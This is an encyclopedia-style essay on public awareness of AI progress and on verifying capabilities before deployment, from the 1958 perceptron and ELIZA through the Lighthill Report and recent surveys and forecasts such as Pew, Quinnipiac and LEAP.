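# Public awareness of AI progress and the verification of machine capabilities before deployment

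## The question, its terms and its earlier forms

Public awareness of AI progress is what people outside the field know or believe about the abilities of current AI systems. Verification means establishing those abilities with evidence that others can check. Survey researchers mostly study public awareness, while engineers and regulators mostly study verification, but the two depend on each other. People such as hospital managers and members of parliament need independent verification because few of them can tell what a system can do by trying it for an afternoon, and the companies that build the systems have a stake in the answer.

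The two remaining questions are how far public understanding departs from the measured state of AI, and whether verification should come before deployment or can follow it. Researchers, reporters and government funders have argued over versions of both since the late 1950s, when machines were far weaker than today's, and have both overestimated and underestimated them.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026 and which can also illustrate the other terms here.

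A *capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Those conditions can change the result substantially. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds puzzle-like tests for AI, published two scores for Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes a task to the model and carries out its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. Both scores are correct, but either is incomplete unless the harness is reported with it. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and it accounts for much of the difference between the two scores.

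The ARC test is an *evaluation*, a structured test of a model's capabilities or behaviour. An evaluation counts as verification only when others can check the evidence. OpenAI also ran its own evaluation of Astra and claims on its launch page that the model leads in cybersecurity, but readers would need an outside tester to check that claim. An *audit* examines whether a company did what its safety commitments or the law require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of danger, and on 1 September 2026 the company placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. An evaluation would test whether Astra belongs at that level, while an audit would check whether OpenAI then applied the safeguards its framework demands. An *evaluator* is any person or body, inside or outside the company, that carries out evaluations or audits.

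*Release* means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. Astra's release began on 3 September, with a limited set of organisations. *Internal use* means running the model inside the company, whether or not it is later released. Astra was in internal use at least four weeks earlier, since Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls. *Deployment* is broader than both and covers any real work the model does, whether through release, internal use or a particular job. A pharmacy chain that had Astra renew prescriptions would be deploying it, and so would OpenAI if its engineers had Astra write the company's code. A model can do months of real work inside a company before its release, and a test just before release comes after all of that work.

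### How quickly impressions age

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest METR's tasks can measure.

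Scores on fixed tests have risen faster still. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version with 43 problems, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 asks the player to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's own figures, the best score by a frontier model was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, 30% in July, and 62.7%, by Astra, in September.

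A model's usefulness at work does not necessarily rise as much as its benchmark scores. Even so, if someone tried a good model in the spring of 2026 and formed a sensible view of its limits, that view would have been outdated by the autumn.

### A card reader and a psychotherapist

On 8 July 1958 the *New York Times* ran a story headlined "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". The US Navy had shown reporters the beginnings of a computer that it expected would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", appeared five days later, and Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* opens its account with it.

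The demonstration behind the story was small. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had devised the perceptron, a design for a machine that learns to sort its inputs into classes. In its simplest form, the machine multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It gives one answer if the total passes a threshold and the other if not. After a mistake, it shifts the weights slightly toward values that would have given the right answer. For the press, Rosenblatt simulated this on the Weather Bureau's two-million-dollar IBM 704. The computer read punched cards marked on either the left or the right, and after fifty attempts the program could tell them apart. According to Smithsonian magazine, the purpose-built machine, the Mark I Perceptron, was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images.

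The reporters' claims about walking and talking came from the Navy, which paid for the work and said what it expected from it. The evidence offered was a demonstration that the designer ran himself. Rosenblatt did little at first to temper expectations. When an interviewer asked what the perceptron could not do, he answered love, hope and despair, in an exchange reprinted in a literary collage from punctum books. By 1960 he was more careful, and described the units of his networks as similar in function to biological neurons "but not necessarily better".

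No one gave a firm account of the limits until 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* that simple machines of this type cannot compute certain elementary things, such as whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. The Navy looks less foolish now than it did then, because today's models, which consist of many layers of units descended from Rosenblatt's, do read, write and talk. But the Navy and Rosenblatt overrated the machine they had, and underestimated by decades how long these abilities would take to develop.

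The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought he could explain why able people made this mistake. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, traced the field's confidence to early successes with simple forms of intelligent behaviour and to a belief that harder forms differ from them only in complexity. Anyone who holds that belief will see each small success as progress towards the full range of intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus had a point about the decade he was writing in, but some of his scepticism went further than the evidence supported, as with his scorn for computer chess, a game he lost to a program in 1967.

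ELIZA is a different case because its builder claimed very little for it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the program in January 1966. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords and picked the one with the highest rank. It then split the sentence according to a template for that keyword, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a stock reply. A user who typed "I am" and a complaint might get back a question about how long they had been that way. If ELIZA found no keyword, it gave a reply that fits anywhere, such as a request to go on. Weizenbaum chose a psychotherapist as the role for his best-known script because a therapist can ask about a boat or a mother without knowing anything about either.

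Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would end the illusion that it understood. He opened the 1966 paper by saying that a program's magic crumbles once someone has explained it, and he later warned that the ease of creating an illusion of understanding carried "a certain danger". Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he reported that the explanation had not worked. His secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists proposed automatic therapy. Other people thought ELIZA was a general solution to the problem of language understanding, though he had expressly denied this. He wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" after very short exposure.

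These are one man's anecdotes, and nobody counted how many users overrated ELIZA or by how much. They still bear on the larger question in a way that the perceptron affair does not. The readers of 1958 depended on a newspaper, but ELIZA's users overrated the program even though they could try it themselves and some had an honest account of how it worked.

### An outsider's report and the replies

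In Britain the demand for proof came from a funder, the Science Research Council. By the early 1970s it was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and it wanted a view from someone with no stake in them. It chose Sir James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge. He tested no programs himself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), he set out to describe how the field looks to a lay person after two months of reading and correspondence.

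Lighthill sorted AI research into three areas: practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a middle area he called "Building Robots". By this he meant machines that mimic human functions, such as hand-eye coordination or common-sense problem solving, without doing a useful job. He found respectable if disappointing progress in automation and brain modelling, and very little in the robot work that was supposed to connect them. He added that the publicity had gone beyond what even most researchers hoped for, and that it now embarrassed them.

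His technical diagnosis was the combinatorial explosion. When a program searches through combinations of items of knowledge, the number of combinations grows explosively as items are added, so a method that works on a table-top of toy blocks can fail on anything larger. The programs that succeeded had a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem written into them. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. Another was chess, where programs had reached the level of a good county club player after twenty-five years, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the rules for scoring positions.

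Lighthill also said what he would count as success, and this part of his report has aged best. The Council printed the survey in 1973 together with several replies (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). Lighthill argued that researchers in automation had to compete with what ordinary engineering achieved over the same years, and he pointed to a British automatic landing system for large aircraft, built with classical control methods. It landed aircraft better than human pilots did, and the Air Registration Board had required convincing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million before certifying it. The Board, an outside body, could establish the system's abilities before passengers depended on it because landing is a single task with a clear definition of failure. Lighthill doubted that anything similar was possible for programs that advise on economic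 planning, where he foresaw serious difficulty in showing that the output must be acceptable.

Lighthill distrusted the field's forecasts. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such predictions with the record of earlier ones. His own record is mixed. He reported a general view, which proved correct, that broad, self-organising systems with large stores of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. But he also wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. His rule that programs succeed only when people write detailed knowledge of the subject into them fitted the programs of 1972 well, but not the general-purpose models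 of the 2020s, which acquire most of their knowledge by training on text.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest of the replies. He accepted Lighthill's three areas and his support for automation and brain modelling, but objected to his treatment of the middle area, "category B". Lighthill had defined it by what it could contribute to the other two, and then found the contribution small. Sutherland thought the B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding the mechanisms that can give rise to intelligent behaviour, describing them formally and drawing out general principles. He could not see how the applied work would flourish without this research. The disagreement is partly about evidence. A robot that stacks blocks slowly is a failure if the purpose is a useful machine, but it might be a good experiment if the purpose is to find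 a principle, and then comparing it with an aircraft landing system misses the point.

The participants' standing also mattered, because Lighthill, the independent judge, had two months' acquaintance with the subject, and the critics who knew it best worked at institutions that received the grants. The country's two main AI groups were at Sussex and Edinburgh. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that Donald Michie had directed a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh since 1966 and had attracted the scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins to it. Both men wrote replies to Lighthill, as did the computer scientist Roger Needham. Lighthill remarked that scientists with military funding tend to avoid public disagreement in the hope of more money for all. He wanted the Council to compare informed views that conflicted.

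A public debate followed at the Royal Institution in June 1973, with Lighthill facing Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the American AI researcher John McCarthy. According to the editors' overview in Lighthill and colleagues, the report still provoked a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted for almost a decade. It had this effect even though Lighthill was an avowed layman and offered his survey as a "highly personal view".

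### Names, promises and the panel of 1984

Three years later, in April 1976, the American AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about loose claims in his own field in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", published in a newsletter for specialists. People remember the paper for its criticism of the "wishful mnemonic", the habit of naming a piece of a program after what its author hopes it does. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and McDermott thought the researcher himself was the person most likely to be misled. The blog post *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his remedy, which is to call the loop "G0034" and then see whether the researcher can convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding.

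This test is easy to apply and strict, since it removes everything except the program's behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short guide by Ireson-Paine with the same title as McDermott's paper, explains two other faults that McDermott criticised. One was the assumption that problems would disappear if the parts of a program could communicate in natural language. The other was researchers' habit of listing the shortcomings of version one and then behaving as if version two existed. That habit does lasting harm, because other people avoid a problem that they believe somebody has solved.

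Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to the names of popular benchmarks, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When a model beat the human score on such a test, the press ran headlines that computers now outdid people at answering questions or understanding language. Readers who believed those headlines made no obvious error, because the exaggeration was already in the test's name, and so even an honest evaluation could spread it.

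By the summer of 1984, AI was attracting a lot of money. Companies were selling expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. Japan had its Fifth Generation project, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had its large Strategic Computing programme. At that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott chaired a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. McDermott described a worst case in which the big programmes fail, the start-ups close and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

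The panellists disagreed about whose expectations mattered. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, had just spent several days at a seminar on AI that the writer Isaac Asimov ran for people from many walks of life. The participants hardly distinguished AI from computers in general. Waldrop found exaggerated hopes among them, above all for education, and equally strong fears of surveillance, unemployment and life as a cog in a machine. He told the researchers to take the fears seriously and to decide what a good news story about AI would contain before complaining about bad ones.

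Roger Schank of Yale thought the press was irrelevant. When he first described his work to strangers twenty years earlier, they were surprised that computers could not do it already, and he thought no article would change that. He worried that large firms were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book, and that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense. He admitted that he had overpromised too. When a colleague warned him about this ten years before, he replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he had not managed to.

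John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon doubted the premise. He had met people who believed that computers can do almost anything, but they dropped that belief and became cautious when he asked how a program might help in their own jobs. He often proposed a more ambitious system than they did. Later in the session, Waldrop agreed that he too had needed to encourage people to be more ambitious once they discussed particulars. The evidence is thin, since it rests on two men's conversations, but it suggests that the same person could overrate what AI can do in general and underrate its usefulness in their own work.

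Then someone in the audience asked the panel to name expert systems from the past five years that were working successfully in practice, apart from the well-known R-1 at Digital Equipment Corporation. John McDermott listed several, but he could not say how regularly companies used most of them or how much money they saved. He said he had been told that the systems were improving and that the people who worked with them saw promise. He spoke with more confidence about a few newer programs at Digital. Nobody else on the panel produced figures either. This was a remarkable gap for a field with so much investment, and B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State had already identified the cause, which was that the field had published no characterisation of what its methods could do. He proposed that researchers list what they knew how to do and state the limits of each advance for the people who would use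 it.

The winter still came, as the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 and DARPA cut its spending at about the same time. Cheaper ordinary workstations probably did as much to ruin the hardware firms as disappointment did. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA on the panel, had expected government money to continue and perhaps grow. John McDermott had expected disappointed customers to become better informed and stay, but Schank's guess about big business was more accurate.

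### After ChatGPT

For the rest of the century and beyond, most people formed their ideas of AI from news, films and other people's accounts. They often expected a lot of it. In a survey from before ChatGPT by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, the median American gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive within ten years. The term roughly meant machines that outperform a typical person at almost all economically relevant work. About a quarter of respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. That share was well above the 2003 figure, though the wording of the question and the way of asking it had changed.

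When OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web in November 2022, anyone with a browser could try a capable system, as a handful of people at MIT had once tried ELIZA. A parent today can watch a child use the kind of teaching machine that Waldrop's seminar guests could only imagine. First-hand experience is better evidence than a headline about a Navy computer, and it ought to have narrowed the gap between public belief and fact.

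However, a person's experience with an AI system is evidence about only one version of that system, under the conditions in which they used it. For example, when OpenAI announced Astra, it gave selected organisations access first and promised it next to paying subscribers and business customers. People who stayed with a free chatbot could read about Astra that week without having used it. Subscribers who did get access used a version that refuses advanced requests in cybersecurity, the field in which OpenAI had judged the model's abilities critical. Ordinary users were also unlikely to set up anything like the harness with which Astra scored 99.9%. Someone who concluded from all this that AI still could not do the harder tasks would be wrong about the model, even if they described their own experience accurately.

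## Whether the public underrates or overrates AI

Some commentators think much of the public judges AI by weak or outdated versions and underrates it. Others think people more often overrate it, because chatbots sound like people and companies advertise them that way. Both camps may also exaggerate the disagreement about abilities, and people may differ mostly over what AI will do to their lives and whether they want it.

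### Old models and free versions

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote on X of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Axios' *The three realities of AI* quotes the post and his complaint that people form their view of AI from a session with the free ChatGPT. But he also thought that someone who paid $200 a month for the best models could easily miss what had changed, because the big gains had come in programming, mathematics and research, and much less in search, writing and advice.

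Karpathy's explanation was partly technical. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. This works best when a computer can do the scoring. A computer can test whether a program works, but there is no comparable check for whether a letter is good. The explanation was also commercial, since companies put more effort into the work that business customers pay most for. So a programmer who watches a model finish days of work in an hour has good reason to be amazed, while someone who asks it for advice may reasonably be unimpressed. Karpathy thought these two groups were talking past each other.

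The version of a product that seems most advanced can be an old one. ChatGPT's voice mode, when asked, gives April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, which makes it a model of the GPT-4o generation. Yet Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out that people naturally assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest.

Shumer (2026) made the same complaint more bluntly in *Something big is happening in AI*, two months before Karpathy. Matt Shumer runs an AI start-up and was writing for the people in his life who don't work in the field. He granted that anyone who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 or early 2024 had been right. Since then, he wrote, he had stopped doing the technical part of his job. He said he now describes an app, leaves for four hours, and comes back to find it built, tested and usually perfect. He put the free versions more than a year behind the paid ones,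 and compared judging AI by them to judging smartphones by a flip phone. Most people use the free versions. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports OpenAI's count of more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, about one in eighteen, and only some of those subscribers use the programming tools that impressed Karpathy and Shumer.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a related gap, *capability overhang*, between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. The company adds that a typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. Such a gap doesn't necessarily mean that people underrate AI. A hospital clerk may know exactly what a model can do and get nothing from it, because the hospital forbids its use or keeps its records on paper. The sevenfold difference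 shows that people use AI differently, but it doesn't show that the lighter users are mistaken about it. OpenAI and Shumer also sell AI, and Shumer advises his readers to take out a $20 subscription. They may still be right, but independent evidence would help.

One of the clips that amused people in the spring showed voice mode failing to work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash. (You have to drive, because the car needs to be there.) Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes Karpathy as later saying that Opus 4.7, which he called state of the art, can restructure a hundred-thousand-line code base but still gets the car wash question wrong. So a subscription would not have fixed the error.

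### Fluent text and salesmanship

Six months before his post, Karpathy had instead warned that public demonstrations, benchmark contests and chatbot conversations make AI seem more capable than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was about ten years away.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington who coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, has a more developed explanation of why people would overrate them. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she distinguishes the forms of language, such as letters and sounds, from its meanings. Fluent speakers, she says, experience the meaning directly without noticing the form. They reflexively use what they know about a writer's beliefs to work out what the writer was trying to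 convey. On her account, a language model handles only the forms, but readers interpret its output by the same reflex and imagine a mind that isn't there.

She also blames the companies for encouraging this. Her examples in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) are chatbots that call themselves "I" and dots that appear on the screen as if someone were typing. She regards warnings of doom and promises of utopia as the same sales story, because both assume that all-powerful machines exist or soon will. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie object to words such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating" for the reason Drew McDermott gave in 1976. They also mention research in which people associated more competence with the term "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems".

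Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people picture AI as something human. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), subjects made choices in a series of decision problems and also predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice. The subjects overrated the model's likeness to themselves, which is a different error from overrating its skill.

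The same distinction applies to Bender's argument. She and Inie hold that even flawless performance of a task would not make a system intelligent. No test score can refute that claim, but the claim doesn't show whether people expect too much of the system's work. Astra's score on Epoch's mathematics problems remains valid whether or not Astra has a mind. To show that the public overrates *capability*, critics need evidence about errors and reliability.

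Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists associated with Princeton, have mostly worked on evidence of that kind. In a conversation for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor said they had found major methodological flaws in models said to predict civil wars, and then similar problems in other fields that had adopted machine learning. He described real adoption as slower and more fragmented than the coverage suggests, and said AI often assists workers without replacing them. Radiologists, for example, remain in demand. The pair have renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology and shifted their focus from the faults of present products to AI's medium-term effects, which they expect to arrive gradually. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on material unlike their training data. Karpathy has come close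 to this position. Dubach also quotes him as saying that users "struggle" once a task falls outside a model's training data.

A forum post, *The 99th percentile illusion in AI*, adds that companies show their best results and users share what astonishes them, so the public comes to expect results that a model achieves only sometimes. The gap between occasional and reliable success can be large. In METR's figures, Mythos Preview's time horizon falls from 16 hours or more to 3 hours and 6 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Someone who relies on the larger figure and gives the model a day's work will be disappointed fairly often.

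### Wanting something different

A person can accept every test result and still object to AI, although both of these accounts assume that the public has misjudged it. In *The three realities of AI*, Axios calls such people "resisters" and says they understand AI, believe they know where it is headed, and want no part of it. One of its examples is a Meta engineer who wrote a viral post about being "done with tech", and who is unlikely to have formed that view from using an outdated free chatbot.

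The strongest form of this view predicts that most of the gap in attitudes would remain even if the gap in knowledge closed. It also predicts that people who know the technology equally well will disagree about it. Axios provides anecdotes, so the evidence for this view has to come from the surveys.

### What people have heard and what they know

Nearly everyone in the United States has heard of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. The share rose by seven points a year until 2025 and then by only one, but Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, so the last change is hard to interpret. Awareness varies widely in other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 of them in the spring of 2025, the median share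 who had heard a lot was 34%, with about half in Japan and 12% in Kenya.

Awareness of this kind is a poor measure of experience. In the February survey, 51% of Americans did not use chatbots at all. When asked which technology AI first brings to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. The survey weakens the claim that people judge AI by an old or free chatbot, because half of American adults do not use one. They get their idea of AI from the news, other people or the summaries at the top of a search page.

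Americans are using AI more but do not feel better informed about it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45% of American adults said in March 2026 that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51%.

Factual questions measure what people know about AI better than self-ratings do. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults such questions about chatbots and published the data, which *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, while a third thought that programmers had written down the rules. On the hardest question, about what a chatbot does when it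 answers, just 28% chose the answer counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script, and 6% said a human in the background writes the reply.

Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up their answers in a database will trust them too much. Some may, but there is little sign that the public in general does. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. The same mistake can also make people expect too little, because a machine that only looks things up could never write an original program or solve an open problem in mathematics. Someone who believes this might overrate a chatbot on dates and quotations and underrate it on tasks that require creating something new.

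Regular users did no better than anyone else on the question about how chatbots answer: 27% got it right and 44% chose the database. They were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that chatbots can make things up (49% against 52%), though a gap that small may be chance. Users get plenty of evidence about whether an answer is helpful but see almost nothing of how the chatbot produced it.

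These surveys cover what people have heard about AI, how much they think they know about it, and what they know about how it works internally. None of them compares people's beliefs about what the best current systems can do with test results, so none directly measures whether the public underrates or overrates AI.

### What the public and the experts expect

The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024, Pew asked a sample of American adults and a group of AI experts the same questions. It recruited the experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences, and their results represent only those who responded. Both surveys predate every model mentioned so far in this section except those of the GPT-4o generation.

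Far more of the experts (56%) than of the public (17%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was wider on productivity, with 74% of experts and 17% of the public saying AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive. Taken alone, these results could mean that experts know better, or that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to go into the field.

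The split between male and female experts is more informative. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Both groups work on AI, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap. Where the public and the experts agreed, both were pessimistic, with only 9% of the public and 11% of the experts thinking AI would be good for elections. These results are roughly what one would expect if attitudes depend heavily on values and on who stands to lose.

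But some of Pew's questions are about AI's abilities, and the public may underrate AI on some of these and overrate it on others. Only 33% of the public thought AI would reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, and there was a smaller gap in the same direction for lawyers. On the other hand, 40% of the public expected AI to think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of experts called this unlikely. The public was also more pessimistic about employment overall, with 64% of adults expecting fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts.

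The share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities has since risen from 56% to 70% in under a year in Quinnipiac's poll, although only 30% of employed adults were worried about their own job. People who thought AI was a toy would be unlikely to answer this way. Respondents seem to credit AI with great power in general but much less power over their own work, as did the visitors that the panellists of 1984 described. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, but they are also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting negative effects, according to Search Engine Journal's report on Pew's 2026 results by age.

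The fullest source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. In one question, respondents predict how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Other questions use METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate.

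| LEAP question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of AI by 2040, mean in summer 2025 | 7.18 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| The same, spring 2026 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, median | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours, median | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

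In nine months the superforecasters moved up by 0.39 points on Silver's scale, the experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The public may not have noticed the progress made in those months. But AI's importance in 2040 also depends on how fast offices and hospitals change, so someone who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor could give a low number while knowing fully what the models can do.

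The questions about time horizons are more directly about capability. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings away, but the public's median forecast for reaching it is 2037 and the experts' is 2030. Both dates look late unless progress slows sharply. On this measure the public underrates the pace of AI, and the experts seem to as well, by a smaller margin. The public's forecast deserves less weight, because few of the people answering are likely to have heard of METR's tasks.

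The public did not underrate AI before ChatGPT. The median respondent to GovAI's survey from that period thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely than not within ten years. LEAP's experts, using a stricter definition, give a median date of 2050 for AGI if it arrives this century.

Question wording can shift such numbers considerably, and there has been a public argument about LEAP's wording. In November 2025, a forum post titled *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticized a question from an earlier wave. The question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. Even the "slow" scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and respondents could not choose anything slower. The critic thought this would raise respondents'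 expectations.

The post also questioned what the answers meant. Panellists had predicted the share of the panel that would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute reported the average as a probability. But a panellist would write 30% for "slow" whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would pick it. One of the report's authors largely defended the design, replying that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, that a short question has to leave things out, and that LEAP's other questions cover the full range. The author agreed, however, that the results needed a clearer description. In December the institute reworded them. Instead of giving a 23% chance of rapid progress, the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

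The criticism does not apply to the figures in the table, which come from different questions. In the same exchange, the report's author said some people believed the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, which a commenter found crazy. Evidently, it is not only the public that disagrees about what current systems can do.

### From a few answers to a general opinion

Nobody can try a model on everything, so people see a few answers and infer how it will do on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) named this inference the *human generalization function* and measured it. The models they tested are now old, but the way people generalize probably changes more slowly.

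The researchers first asked a participant how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Then they showed the participant whether a model had answered a different question correctly and asked for a new estimate. The change between the two estimates is the generalisation. The researchers collected almost 19,000 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, since success on a question about a TV sitcom, for example, seems to have no bearing on arithmetic. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and later used it to predict their reactions. The average predicted chance that a participant would update was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

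One puzzle from the study shows how people can overrate a model. Alice, Bob and Claire play on a football team and swap positions several times, and the model has to work out where one of them ends up. Participants who saw a model track Claire correctly became more confident that it would also track Alice in a nearly identical puzzle. That inference would be reasonable for a person, because anyone who can follow the first set of swaps can follow the second. But Llama-2, an open model from Meta, got the first right and the second wrong, so a user who had tested it on Claire and then relied on it for Alice would have been given a wrong answer.

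The car-wash clip leads people to underrate AI. It shows ChatGPT's voice mode failing a question that any child could answer. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people gave lower estimates of a system's accuracy when it failed at something easy than when it failed at something hard. Vafa and colleagues' predictions follow the same pattern, with a right answer about colours doing little for people's confidence in a model's chemistry and a wrong one lowering it. The viewer concludes that something that can't manage a car wash can't manage a large program. That reasoning would be sound about a colleague, but it can fail for AI for two reasons. The same model can be very uneven, as Opus 4.7 is, doing some tasks badly and others brilliantly. The voice mode in the clip also runs on a much older model than the one that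 writes code under the same brand.

The researchers also worked out how such inferences affect a model's accuracy when people act on them. Suppose a model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it do well at the first two might reasonably trust it with all three. If the user sends ten questions of each kind, it gets 20 out of 30 right. A weaker model that can only do arithmetic, and that the user trusts only with arithmetic, gets ten out of ten. The better model does worse in use because its successes lead people to rely on it where it fails.

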